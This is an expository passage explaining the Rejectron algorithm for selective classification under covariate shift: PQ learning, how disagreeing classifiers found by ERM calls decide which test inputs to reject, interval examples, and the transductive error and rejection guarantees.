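# The Rejectron algorithm: using disagreement on unlabelled test data to decide when to abstain

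## Why shifted test data call for abstention and unlabelled examples

Rejectron is a machine-learning algorithm that decides when a classifier should abstain, or give no answer. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for example medical scans into normal and abnormal. Most classifiers answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in their training data. Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Tauman Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Omar Montasser designed Rejectron in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) for the case where new inputs may differ from the training data in any way. The algorithm searches for other classifiers that fit the training data but disagree with the original classifier on the new inputs, and it abstains wherever they disagree. The paper proves that Rejectron makes few mistakes on the new inputs and seldom abstains on inputs like the training ones.

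### Learning from labelled examples

In binary classification, an unknown target function f gives every input x its correct label, 0 or 1, such as 1 for an abnormal scan and 0 for a normal one. A learner receives n training inputs with their labels and outputs a classifier h, which should also agree with f on later inputs. Theorists model the training inputs as independent draws from a training distribution P, and the later inputs as draws from a test distribution Q. For example, P could describe a hospital's archived lung scans from before 2019, and Q the scans that arrive in the spring of 2020.

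Textbook theory assumes that P and Q are the same. Under covariate shift, they differ but f stays fixed. For example, the old archive contains no COVID-19 scans and the new intake does, but the standard for an abnormal scan has not changed. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantees require f to stay fixed. They give the example of explicit-image detection, where US law makes the legality of an image depend on the image alone. If the law changed between training and use, f would change too, and the guarantees would no longer apply.

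The learner also needs some restriction on f, because otherwise it could learn nothing from the training labels about any other input. Learning theory restricts f to a fixed class C of candidate classifiers. A simple and useful example is the class of intervals on a line. Each classifier in this class labels the numbers from a to b as 1 and all other numbers as 0, much as a laboratory marks a range of blood readings as healthy. An empirical risk minimiser, or ERM, takes a labelled dataset and returns a classifier in C with the fewest errors on it. Given readings 3, 5 and 6 with label 1 and readings 1 and 9 with label 0, an ERM for intervals might return [3, 6] or [2, 8], since both make no errors.

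The VC dimension d measures the richness of a class as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, d = 2, because they can produce all four labellings of two points but cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 from left to right. In the realizable setting, f belongs to C, so the healthy range is an interval and no reading is mislabelled. When P = Q and the setting is realizable, an ERM is enough, and the number of examples it needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to d, whatever P is. But this guarantee covers only the inputs that P tends to produce, and Q may produce others.

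### Two ways in which an arbitrary Q defeats a learner

Suppose P puts all its probability on the reading 5, which has label 1. Even a million training examples then show only that 5 has label 1. The intervals [4, 6] and [4, 20] both fit this, but they disagree about the reading 15. If Q puts all its probability on 15, a classifier that has to answer will be wrong on every test input for one of these two targets. Neither extra training data nor the unlabelled test inputs can determine which target is correct, because neither reveals the label of 15, so the learner needs to be allowed to abstain.

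Being able to abstain is still not enough if the learner must fix its rule for abstaining before it sees any test inputs. Suppose a filter for explicit images mislabels one ordinary image in a thousand and abstains on images that look unusual. A spammer who finds one image that the filter accepts and mislabels can send ten thousand near-copies of it. Because no single copy looks unusual, the filter doesn't abstain, and its error rate on the day's traffic approaches 100%. This can also happen without malice. A new disease may produce many similar scans that each look normal, even though the cluster as a whole should arouse suspicion.

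Most research on adversarial inputs seeks classifiers that withstand imperceptible changes to ordinary inputs, but spammers also make conspicuous ones. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Kan Yuan and others found distortions such as a large coloured rectangle laid over explicit images used in online promotion.

Caution alone cannot protect a rule fixed in advance from the spammer, as an example with intervals shows. Suppose the line is cut into a million pieces that are equally probable under P, f assigns label 1 to just one piece picked at random, and Q puts all its probability on that piece. A thousand training inputs miss the piece about 99.9% of the time, so the learner almost always sees only label 0. If it then predicts 0 wherever it answers, and answers on 90% of inputs from P, there is about a 90% chance that the hidden piece lies in the answered region and the learner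 gets every test input wrong. If it answers on half of P instead, it rejects 50% of P and has an expected error rate of about 50% on Q. The two rates add up to roughly 100% however cautious the learner is. Predicting 1 on part of the line does not help, since f might equally well be 0 everywhere.

Unlabelled test inputs solve this problem. If a thousand of them fall in one piece that contains no training input, the learner can easily detect this and reject the piece, which has only a millionth of P's probability. Goldwasser and colleagues give a general rule for the case where all training labels are 0. The training inputs divide the line into gaps, and the learner rejects every gap that holds more than k test inputs and predicts 0 everywhere else.

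The learner makes at most k errors because an interval that contains no training input lies inside a single gap, so all the inputs with true label 1 are in the same gap. The learner rejects that gap if it holds more than k test inputs, and otherwise can make at most k mistakes there. With 10,000 training inputs, 10,000 test inputs and k = 100, the error rate is at most 1%, and the learner rejects fewer than 100 of the 10,001 gaps. If those gaps are of ordinary width, they hold about 1% of P. Even if someone who has seen the training data crowds the test inputs into the widest gaps, the rejected gaps hold only about 6% of P on average.

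The case is even easier when some training labels are 1. Every reading between the lowest and highest positive examples must then have label 1, and every reading beyond the nearest negative example on either side must have label 0. Only readings in the two gaps next to the positive examples are uncertain, so the learner makes no errors if it rejects them.

### The definition of PQ learning

A selective classifier consists of a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it answers. For x in S it outputs h(x), and for any other x it abstains, or, in the usual term, rejects x. Two numbers describe its performance on a distribution D:

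- the rejection rate, rej_D = Pr[x is not in S],
- the error rate, err_D = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x) and x is in S],

with x drawn from D in both cases. The error rate is a share of all inputs, including the rejected ones. A selective classifier that answers on half of its inputs and gets a tenth of those answers wrong has an error rate of 5%. Much of the literature would report 10% for the same classifier, because it counts errors among accepted inputs only.

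Goldwasser and colleagues combine the two rates into one requirement. A learner L (ε, δ, n)-PQ-learns a class C if, for all distributions P and Q and every target f in C, the selective classifier that it builds from n labelled inputs drawn from P and n unlabelled inputs drawn from Q satisfies

Pr[ rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the two samples. L PQ-learns C, without further qualification, if it runs in polynomial time and there is a polynomial p such that the condition holds for every ε, δ > 0 as soon as n ≥ p(1/ε, 1/δ). With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for instance, the learner must succeed in at least 99% of cases, and success means that rejections on P and errors on Q together come to no more than 5%. When P = Q, this is close to the standard notion of "probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

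The definition counts rejections on P, even though the classifier will be used on Q, because no careful learner can guarantee a low rejection rate on an arbitrary Q. In the example where P produces only the reading 5 and Q only the reading 15, a careful learner should reject every test input. If the definition ignored rejections, a learner that always abstains would count as perfect. Counting rejections on P rules this out but still allows a learner to reject inputs unlike the training data. If the rejection rate on P is zero, the classifier answers every test input that P could also have produced. The share of test inputs it rejects depends on how far Q is from P.

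The definition sets no explicit limit on errors on P, though a user would surely want one. To obtain one, Goldwasser and colleagues give the learner unlabelled inputs of which half, on average, come from P and half from Q, and require its rejection rate on P plus its error rate on this mixture to be at most ε/2. The error rate on the mixture is the average of err_P and err_Q, so the resulting classifier has rej_P + err_P + err_Q ≤ ε. The same method works for several test distributions at once, if the learner meets a proportionally stricter target.

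In PQ learning, an adversary may choose Q with full knowledge of f, P and the learner's code, but must do so before the training sample is drawn. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a transductive setting, in which the test inputs arrive as one batch and the learner is judged on that batch. The adversary is stronger in this setting because it sees the training data and the finished classifier h before choosing any test batch it likes. The learner then chooses S. This order matters because the spammer with the repeated image wins exactly when the learner chooses S before seeing the test batch.

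### Earlier work on abstaining and on shifted data

The idea of a machine that declines to answer goes back to the reading of bank cheques. C. K. Chow published the founding paper in 1957 (reprinted in Agrawala, 1977). Chow's system turned each character, printed in magnetic ink, into an electrical signal and calculated how probable that signal was under each possible character. It then named the most probable character, unless that character's share of the total probability fell below a threshold, in which case it rejected the signal. Chow proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors. The proof assumes that the statistics of the printing and the noise are known, but Chow conceded that the noise is usually hard to estimate realistically.

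That is abstention because of ambiguity, since the signal might be a 3 or an 8. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates it from rejection because of novelty, where the input is too unlike the training data to trust the prediction. Novelty is the obvious worry under covariate shift, and a check for it would catch the reading 15. It would not catch the spammer's image, which is neither ambiguous to the filter nor unusual on its own. Only the number of copies is unusual, and a rule that examines one input at a time cannot detect that.

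Learning theorists came to abstention by asking for classifiers that are never wrong. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, required a learner to output a program with three possible answers, "Yes", "No" and "I don't know". The program must never give a false "Yes" or "No", and with high probability it must output "I don't know" only rarely. Their learner keeps a list of every candidate formula that fits the examples so far and answers only when all of them agree. Since the true formula is on the list, a unanimous answer must be correct. The set of all classifiers in the class that fit the training data perfectly is called the version space, and agreement among all of them is still the safest basis for an answer.

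Covariate shift cannot cause a learner of this kind to make errors, because any answer it gives is correct whatever Q is. Its drawback is how often it abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, showed that for a finite class the share of inputs rejected by the unanimity rule shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. (They assume P = Q, and their "risk" counts errors only among accepted inputs, but the two conventions agree when there are no errors.) For infinite classes, abstention can be much more frequent. They give a distribution on which any zero-error learner of linear classifiers must reject every input. Similarly, a zero-error learner of intervals that has seen only negative examples must reject every point outside the training set, because a tiny interval of 1s could surround any such point.

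A related line of work does not assume that inputs come from a distribution. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, introduced a model in which inputs arrive one at a time in any order. The learner answers or says "I don't know", and learns the true label after each prediction, but it may never answer wrongly. Here too, forbidding errors can force the learner to abstain often. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, calculated how often for intervals that start at 0 and have an unknown endpoint. With a million possible endpoints, an adversary can force the learner to say "I don't know" 999,999 times. If the learner may make one mistake, about 1,400 abstentions are enough.

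PQ learning makes a similar trade-off by tolerating an error rate of up to ε. It differs in that the learner never finds out the true label of a test input, but sees the test inputs together before deciding where to abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that this division into labelled training data and unlabelled test data seems to make the problem easier than the one-at-a-time version, in which intervals on the real line are impossible to learn.

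Research on covariate shift had used unlabelled test inputs for years before 2020, but without abstention. One standard technique weights each training example by how much more often Q produces such inputs than P does. Weighting cannot help with inputs that P never produces, because there are no training examples of them to weight, so guarantees in this literature tend to assume that P covers everything Q can produce. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner that learning under covariate shift is intractable in the worst case without such assumptions. That result applies to learners that must answer on every input, so it does not rule out PQ learning, which allows abstention. Abstention and unlabelled test inputs had each been used before, but according to Goldwasser and colleagues, nobody had used unlabelled inputs from a different Q to decide where to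 abstain, and there was no guarantee for arbitrary P and Q even for intervals.

### Where the unlabelled test inputs come from

This approach assumes that the learner can see the test inputs before it commits to any answers. Services that classify in batches already meet this condition. Others must answer at once, but Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that they can still run the method in retrospect. An image filter could label pictures as they arrive, then review each day's traffic overnight, flagging suspicious clusters for a person to inspect and perhaps blocking some images. A hospital could learn that a group of its scans did not fit the training data, which would be valuable even after the first readings had gone out. A late rejection does not undo a wrong diagnosis, however, so in such uses the guarantee applies to the review and not to the original answers.

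In NeurIPS's public reviews of *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), the first referee raised a more basic doubt about whether the set-up ever arises naturally. A developer would have to know that P is unrepresentative, be able to collect inputs from Q, and then not label them. The referee found this combination implausible and added that skipping the labelling to save money would be unethical.

Goldwasser and colleagues answer in the published paper with the case of a platform that classifies messages. It may train on public messages and then apply the classifier to private ones as well. The software can process the private messages, but privacy concerns may prohibit people from reading and labelling them. This is a fair reply for that case. Labels can also be unavailable when a new disease or a new kind of spam first appears, because they come later than the inputs, if at all. But the referee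 is right about cases where a developer can get correct labels for a good-sized sample from Q, since ordinary training on that sample would then be enough, with no need to abstain.

The same referee worried about an arms race, in which an adversary learns which inputs the classifier accepts and attacks from within that set. The transductive setting addresses this concern. Rejectron is deterministic, so an adversary can compute in advance which S a batch will produce, but the guarantee still holds for every batch. After the reply, the referee wrote that most of the main points had been addressed, but left the score at 5 because the experiments had not tested the full algorithms. The other two referees were favourable, and the NeurIPS meta-review recommended acceptance, calling the paper an "exciting contribution".

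The exchange also influenced the paper's advice about use. The referee's example of a natural shift was a face detector trained mainly on light-skinned faces and then applied to dark-skinned ones. The published version, with thanks to an anonymous reviewer, gives face classification as a case where PQ learning should not be used. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 finding that commercial gender classifiers were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. They recommend a more diverse training sample, even at greater expense, or in some cases no machine learning at all.

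Goldwasser et al. hope that abstention might spare under-represented groups some harmful misclassifications, but they also list ways it could hurt these groups. System designers could use it as an alternative to collecting representative data. The classifier may abstain more often for one group than for another, or withhold answers that would have been correct. It may also single out people who would prefer to remain anonymous. The definition of PQ learning doesn't prevent uneven abstention, because rej_P is an average over the whole training distribution. If a group supplies 1% of the inputs from P, a classifier can reject all of them and still have a rejection rate of only 1%.

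## How Rejectron chooses which inputs to reject

When every training label is 0, a learner of intervals can limit its errors by rejecting the test inputs in each gap between training inputs that holds more than k of them. Rejectron extends this idea to any class C by using disagreements between classifiers instead of gaps. If a classifier in C fits all the training data but disagrees with the base classifier h on many test inputs, the training data provide no reason to prefer h, and h may be wrong on all of those test inputs. Rejectron searches for such classifiers one at a time and rejects the test inputs on which they differ from h.

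### The steps of the algorithm

Rejectron takes n labelled training inputs, n unlabelled test inputs, an error parameter ε between 0 and 1, and a weight Λ, which is normally n + 1. It also needs an ERM for C. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, gives the algorithm as short pseudocode, which amounts to the following steps:

1. Run the ERM on the labelled training data to obtain h.
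2. Let S be the set of inputs on which h and all the disagreeing classifiers found so far give the same label. At the start there are no disagreeing classifiers, so S contains every possible input.
3. Find the classifier c in C with the highest score.
4. If that score is at most ε, stop and output h together with S. Otherwise add c to the list of disagreeing classifiers and go back to step 2.

The score of a classifier c is

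score(c) = (share of test inputs that are in S and on which c and h differ) − Λ × (share of training inputs on which c and h differ).

Both shares are out of n, even in later rounds when S contains fewer of the test inputs. The first share leaves out test inputs that Rejectron has already rejected, so each round has to find new disagreement. If the first share included them, the second round would return the first round's classifier again.

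The weight Λ ensures that the highest-scoring classifier agrees with h on every training input. If c differs from h on even one training input, the penalty is at least Λ/n = (n + 1)/n, which is more than 1. The first share is at most 1, so c has a negative score. But h is also in C and scores exactly 0, so c cannot have the highest score.

In the realizable setting, h makes no training errors, so every disagreeing classifier also fits the training labels perfectly and is therefore in the version space. Rejectron never rejects a training input, because h and these classifiers all agree on the training data.

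This argument works for any Λ larger than the number of training inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues use this fact to deal with an adversary who adds extra, correctly labelled inputs to the training set. The additions can remove wrong candidates from the version space but never f, so the guarantees still hold if the user raises Λ above the new number of training inputs. (Noisy labels call for a smaller Λ, because f itself may then disagree with some training labels.)

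### An example with intervals

Let C be the class of intervals on a line, including the empty interval, which labels every number 0. The training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all labelled 0, and the ERM returns the empty interval as h. The ten test inputs are five at 3.5, two at 7.5, and one each at 5.5, 1 and 2. So n = 10 and Λ = 11, and we set ε = 0.15.

In round 1, the interval [3.1, 3.9] differs from h on five of the ten test inputs and on no training input, so it scores 0.5. An interval between 7 and 8 can score at most 0.2, and one between 5 and 6 at most 0.1. The interval [3.5, 7.5] covers both clusters and the test input between them, eight test inputs in all, but it also covers the training inputs 4, 5, 6 and 7, so it scores 0.8 − 11 × 0.4 = −3.6. The highest score is therefore 0.5. Other intervals between 3 and 4 that contain 3.5 tie with [3.1, 3.9], and we assume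 that the ERM returns this one. Since 0.5 is greater than ε, Rejectron adds the interval to its list and rejects every number in it.

In round 2, the five test inputs at 3.5 no longer count. The best remaining choice is an interval such as [7.1, 7.9], which scores 0.2, so Rejectron rejects that interval as well.

In round 3, only the test inputs at 5.5, 1 and 2 are left. An interval around 5.5 scores 0.1. An interval that covers the test input at 1 must also cover the training input at 1, so it scores 0.1 − 1.1 = −1. The best score is 0.1, which is below ε, so Rejectron stops.

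Rejectron has rejected seven of the ten test inputs and predicts 0 for the other three. The predictions at 1 and 2 must be right, because the training data contain both numbers with label 0. Only the prediction at 5.5 could be wrong, so the error rate on the batch is at most 10%.

The prediction at 5.5 is no better supported than the predictions at 3.5, since the training data doesn't determine the correct label at either point. Rejectron treats them differently because h gets half the batch wrong if the true interval lies around 3.5, but only one test input wrong if it lies around 5.5. It's also possible that h is right everywhere. If f is the empty interval, all seven rejections were unnecessary, but the learner can't find this out without more labels.

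The parameter ε sets how much of this risk is acceptable. With ε = 0.05, Rejectron would also reject the interval around 5.5, and then no error on the batch would be possible. With ε = 0.3, it would stop after round 1 and accept the two test inputs at 7.5, risking a 20% error rate.

Rejectron would reject the same seven test inputs if the ERM had returned h = [3.2, 3.8] instead of the empty interval. This h also makes no training errors. It predicts 1 at 3.5 and 0 at 7.5, and the interval [7.2, 7.8] predicts the reverse, so the two disagree on seven test inputs. That gives [7.2, 7.8] a score of 0.7, and Rejectron rejects both clusters in a single round. The next round finds only the test input at 5.5, and Rejectron stops without rejecting it.

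### Clusters that no single classifier can separate

With intervals, a suspicious cluster sits in a gap that one classifier can pick out, but this is not true of every class. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the problem with halfspaces, which in the plane are classifiers that label one side of a straight line 1 and the other side 0. Suppose the negative training inputs lie on the left, the positive ones lie on the right, and a dense cluster of test inputs lies between them, close to the negatives.

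Training inputs lie to the left and to the right of the cluster, so no straight line separates the cluster from all of them. A linear classifier trained to tell test inputs from training inputs therefore can't be used to reject the whole cluster without also rejecting some training inputs.

Rejectron can still isolate the cluster because it compares two lines. If h runs to the right of the cluster, it labels the cluster negative. Another line can run to the left, between the cluster and the negative training inputs, and label the cluster positive. Both lines classify all the training inputs correctly, but they disagree on the region between them, which contains the cluster. Rejectron finds the second line and rejects that region. It also rejects test inputs far from all the training data if enough of them lie where another line that fits the training data would change their labels.

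### How one ERM call finds the best classifier

In the interval example we could find the best classifier by looking at the gaps, but a rich class may contain far too many candidates to check. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the ERM can do the search if Rejectron gives it a suitable artificial dataset, made up as follows:

- each training input, with the label that h gives it, copied Λ times,
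- each test input still in S, included once, with the opposite of the label that h gives it.

Consider how many errors a classifier c makes on this dataset. It makes Λ errors for each training input on which it differs from h. On the test inputs the labels are flipped, so c makes an error wherever it agrees with h. The total is therefore

Λ × (training inputs on which c and h differ) + (test inputs in S) − (test inputs in S on which c and h differ),

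which equals (test inputs in S) − n × score(c). The number of test inputs in S is fixed during a round, so the classifier with the fewest errors is also the one with the highest score. (Flipping a label in this way is only possible with two classes, since with more there would be several other labels to choose from.)

The base classifier h makes an error on every test input in the artificial dataset and on none of the training inputs. The score of c is thus the number of errors that c saves compared with h, divided by n. For the interval example with h empty, the three rounds look like this:

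| Round | Test inputs in S | Size of artificial dataset | Errors of h | Errors of best classifier | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 120 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 115 | 5 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 113 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 |

The artificial dataset has at most (Λ + 1)n examples, which is 120 here. With 10,000 training inputs and 10,000 test inputs, the limit is about 100 million, and almost all of these examples are copies of training inputs. If the ERM accepts weighted examples, Rejectron can give each training input a weight of Λ instead of copying it, so the dataset needs only 20,000 examples.

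A more serious difficulty for the ERM is that the artificial dataset usually contains contradictory labels, even when the original labels are clean. In round 1 of the example, the number 1 appears eleven times with label 0 and once with label 1, so no classifier can get all twelve right. The ERM must therefore find the classifier in C with the fewest errors, which for many classes is much harder to compute than finding a classifier that fits the data perfectly when one exists.

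### The number of rounds and the handling of new inputs

A winning classifier has no training disagreements, so its score is the share of test inputs that Rejectron newly rejects in that round. Every round except the last has a score above ε and therefore removes more than a share ε of the test inputs from S. Rejected test inputs never return, so there can be at most 1/ε of these rounds, and the list contains at most 1/ε disagreeing classifiers. With ε = 0.15 the limit is six, no matter how many test inputs there are or how rich the class is.

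Rejectron makes few ERM calls for the same reason. It needs one call to find h, one for each disagreeing classifier, and one for the last search, which finds no good enough classifier. In the interval example, it makes four calls.

During training, Rejectron stores only the classifiers and a record of which test inputs are still in S, because S may contain infinitely many inputs and so cannot be stored as a list. After each round, it updates this record by running the new classifier on at most n test inputs.

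When a new input arrives later, the program runs h and all the disagreeing classifiers on it. If they all give the same label, the program outputs that label. Otherwise it rejects the input. In the example, h, [3.1, 3.9] and [7.1, 7.9] all give the number 4.2 the label 0, so the program predicts 0. But [7.1, 7.9] gives 7.3 the label 1, so the program rejects 7.3. Neither decision requires another call to the ERM.

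### Rejecting wherever the version space disagrees

Rejectron compares h with only a few members of the version space, whereas Rivest and Sloan's unanimity rule uses all of them. The unanimity rule, which El-Yaniv and Wiener call the consistent selective strategy, rejects exactly the inputs on which at least two members disagree, a set known as the disagreement region.

The disagreement region is also central to active learning, where the learner can ask for labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) describes CAL, an algorithm that David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner published in 1994. CAL receives unlabelled inputs one at a time and requests a label only if the input is in the disagreement region, since it can infer the label of any other input from the labels it already has. Each requested label removes some classifiers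 from the version space, so the disagreement region tends to shrink. A PQ learner never receives labels for its test inputs, so its disagreement region stays as large as the training data left it.

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no rule can accept more inputs than the unanimity rule and still guarantee zero errors. Suppose another rule labels some input x in the disagreement region. At least one member of the version space gives x a different label, and this member could be f. An adversary can then choose a distribution that produces the same training set with positive probability and also sometimes produces x, where the other rule would make an error. Rejectron can accept more only because it tolerates an error rate of up to ε.

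The unanimity rule can be practical to run. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener check each new input x by making two copies of the training set, adding x to one as a positive example and to the other as a negative example. If each copy can be fitted by some linear classifier, the classifiers in the version space disagree about x and the rule rejects it. This takes two computations for every new input, whereas Rejectron does all its searching before the first new input arrives.

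In the interval example, all the training labels are 0, so the disagreement region is the whole line except the ten training inputs. The unanimity rule therefore accepts only the test inputs at 1 and 2 and rejects the other eight.

The unanimity rule rejects only one more input in the test batch than Rejectron does, but it rejects far more new inputs from P. Suppose P is uniform between 0.5 and 10.5. New inputs from P will almost never be whole numbers, so the unanimity rule rejects nearly all of them. Rejectron rejects only those in [3.1, 3.9] and [7.1, 7.9], which make up 16% of P.

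More training data would not help the unanimity rule here. Heinzler uses the star number to explain which classes have this problem. Roughly, it is the largest number of inputs whose labels under some classifier can each be changed, without changing the others, by switching to another classifier in the class. The star number is infinite for intervals, because switching from the empty interval to a tiny one can change any single point's label from 0 to 1.

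Thresholds, which assign label 1 to every number up to some cutoff and 0 to every number above it, have a star number of 2, because only the nearest number on each side of the cutoff can change its label without changing any others. If inputs arrive one at a time from a fixed distribution and the learner sees each label afterwards, the unanimity rule for thresholds abstains on average at most about 14 times in the first 1,000 inputs. Heinzler reports that when the star number is infinite, the number of abstentions grows in proportion to the number of inputs for some distributions.

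In El-Yaniv and Wiener's worst case for linear classifiers, the inputs lie on two circular arcs that bulge towards each other, like the brackets in ")(", and f is a straight line between them. For any two neighbouring training inputs on the same arc, some line fits all the training data but cuts off the stretch of arc between them and gives it the wrong label. Every new input lies on such a stretch, so the unanimity rule rejects them all, however large the training set is.

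### Why the test inputs allow fewer rejections

The unanimity rule has to reject every input on which any candidates disagree, because it must be safe for every f in the version space and every possible test input. Rejectron only has to limit each candidate's disagreements with h separately. When it stops, each remaining candidate disagrees with h on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only disagreements in S. Since f is one of these candidates, h's errors in S are limited to the same fraction, even if the candidates' disagreements together cover the whole line.

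Suppose there are 100 training inputs on a line, all with label 0, and 100 test inputs, no two of them in the same gap. Every test input lies in the disagreement region, so the unanimity rule rejects all 100. But an interval that fits the training data must lie within one gap, so it covers at most one test input. If h is the empty interval and ε = 0.02, the best score in round 1 is 0.01. This is below ε, so Rejectron stops, accepts all 100 test inputs and makes at most one error.

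Similarly, a single line that fits the training data can cut off at most one sliver from each of the two arcs. If the test inputs are spread along the arcs in the same way as the training inputs, no such line disagrees with h on many test inputs, so Rejectron should reject few, if any.

The difference is also large in finite classes. In the earlier example, the line is cut into a million equally probable pieces, and each classifier gives the label 1 to at most one piece. After 1,000 training inputs with label 0, the unanimity rule must reject every piece that contains no training input, which is at least 99.9% of P. If h predicts 0 everywhere and ε = 0.1, Rejectron rejects only pieces that contain more than a tenth of the test inputs. There can be at most nine such pieces, which together make up less than 0.001% of P. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a similar class of single-point classifiers to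 show that a zero-error rule may need a number of training examples proportional to the number of classifiers in the class.

Rejectron can pick out the few regions of the input space worth rejecting only because it has the unlabelled test inputs, which show which of the many possible mistakes would affect a large part of the batch.

Using only a few disagreeing classifiers also helps to keep rejections on P low. Rejectron's set S depends on h and at most 1/ε other members of C, and it contains all n training inputs. If a rule this simple accepts every input in a large sample from P, it is likely to accept most other inputs from P. Goldwasser and colleagues turn this reasoning into a proof. The unanimity rule also accepts every training input, but the set it accepts can be as complicated as the training set itself. In the interval example, that set consists of ten isolated points, so we can't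 infer from its containing the training inputs that it contains other inputs from P. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that, under their own rule too, more training data need not lead to more accepted inputs, because the accepted set can also become more complex.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a more general reason why a few classifiers are enough. It extends Rejectron to programs that take a sequence of actions and stop when they can no longer act reliably. Such a program follows a base policy, the counterpart of h, and checks it against a small set of "validators" from the version space. A validator set fails on a test sequence with respect to another member of the version space if that member disagrees with the base policy before any validator does.

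Goel and colleagues prove that for any tolerance ρ there is a way to draw validator sets at random so that, for every member of the version space, the expected share of test sequences with such a failure is at most ρ. Each set needs at most 1/ρ validators, rounded up, regardless of the size of the class or the length of the sequences. With ρ = 0.15, that is seven validators. Rejectron chooses its disagreeing classifiers one at a time, always taking the highest-scoring one, but the limit on their number is almost the same.

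Rejectron has an advantage over the unanimity rule only if the batch is large enough. In a batch of five test inputs, a single disagreement has a score of 0.2. If ε = 0.15, that score is above ε, so Rejectron continues until no member of the version space disagrees with h on any accepted test input. It therefore rejects the same inputs as the unanimity rule. Rejectron can leave a disputed test input in S only if the batch contains at least 1/ε test inputs, which here means seven or more.

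## Error and rejection guarantees, and the number of examples they need

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main guarantees for Rejectron. The transductive guarantee limits Rejectron's errors and needless rejections on the batch of test inputs it receives, even if an adversary composed the batch. The PQ guarantee also covers later inputs from the same test distribution. Both assume the realizable setting and an exact ERM.

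### What the adversary knows and when it moves

The transductive setting is a game with four moves:

1. The learner trains h on n labelled inputs from P.
2. Chance draws another n inputs from P, which form the original batch.
3. The adversary replaces as many of these inputs as it likes with inputs of its own. It knows P, f, h, the training inputs, the original batch and the learner's code, and it has unlimited computing power.
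4. The learner receives the altered batch, without being told which inputs are new, and chooses S.

This kind of adversary is called "white-box" because it can inspect h. It can't change the correct labels, since f determines the label of every input, including the new ones.

The guarantee limits errors on the altered batch and rejections on the original batch. It can't limit rejections on the altered batch, just as PQ learning can't limit rejections on Q, but it does limit false rejections, which are rejections of inputs the adversary didn't change. Suppose Rejectron's S leaves out at most 6% of an original batch of 100,000 inputs, and the adversary has replaced 30,000 of them. Then Rejectron falsely rejects at most 6,000 of the 70,000 unchanged inputs and rejects at most 36,000 inputs in total.

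This setting counts rejections on a finite batch rather than on P itself because a useless learner could otherwise succeed. If P is spread evenly over a huge set, a learner could reject exactly the inputs in the batch and accept everything else. Its rejection rate on P would be close to zero and it would make no errors, but it would label none of the inputs in the batch.

### Why the batch contains few errors

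Rejectron stops only when no classifier in C scores above ε, and in the realizable setting f is one of these classifiers. Since f and h agree on every training input, f incurs no penalty, and its score is the error rate on the batch. The error rate is therefore at most ε, even if Rejectron never finds f.

The argument involves no probability, and it doesn't depend on d or the amount of training data. A user with only fifty training examples can set ε = 0.05 and be certain that at most 5% of the batch is both accepted and misclassified. With a small training set, however, Rejectron may reject far too much. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the user can estimate the rejection rate from held-out inputs.

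### Why Rejectron rejects little of P

Rejectron never rejects a training input. The original batch comes from the same distribution as the training inputs, so Rejectron is unlikely to reject much of it. The proof quantifies how unlikely this is.

Suppose 2n inputs are drawn from P and split at random into a training set and an original batch of n each. One fixed rule that rejects s of the 2n inputs accepts the whole training set only if all s land in the original batch. The first lands there with probability 1/2, and each later one has a slightly lower probability given that the earlier ones did, so the probability that all s do is at most 2^(−s). For s = 20, this is less than one in a million.

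Rejectron, however, chooses its rule after seeing the data, and the adversary influences the choice. The proof therefore has to cover every rule that Rejectron might end up with. Rules that treat all 2n inputs alike count as one. Sauer's lemma, a standard result in learning theory, implies that a class of VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most about (2n)^d ways. Intervals, for example, can label 20 points in only 211 of the 1,048,576 conceivable ways, and (2n)^d is 400 in this case. Rejectron's rule depends on h and T disagreeing classifiers, so there are at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) rules. The probability that any of them accepts the whole training set but rejects s or more inputs from the original batch is at most

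(2n)^(d(T+1)) × 2^(−s).

Let d = 10, n = 100,000 and ε = 0.0594. Rejectron can then find at most 16 disagreeing classifiers, or 17 classifiers including h. There are at most 200,000^170 rules, or about 2^2994. For s = 2,998, the probability above is just under 5%. So with probability at least 95%, Rejectron rejects less than 3% of the original batch.

This limit holds for all the rules at once, and any batch the adversary submits leads Rejectron to one of those rules. The adversary therefore gains nothing from seeing both samples before it acts.

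### Trading errors against rejections

There are at most 1/ε disagreeing classifiers, so T + 1 is at most 2/ε. Substituting this into the calculation gives the general transductive trade-off. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following limits hold for every batch that the adversary could submit:

- error rate on the altered batch ≤ ε,
- rejection rate on the original batch ≤ (2d log₂(2n)/ε + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

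Halving ε roughly doubles the limit on rejections. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, that limit is 2.9% for ε = 0.12, 5.9% for ε = 0.06 and 12% for ε = 0.03. For ε = 0.01 it is 35%. (The direct count gave 3% for ε = 0.0594 because 2/ε is almost twice the true number of classifiers.)

To balance the two rates, Goldwasser and colleagues set ε to

√(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n,

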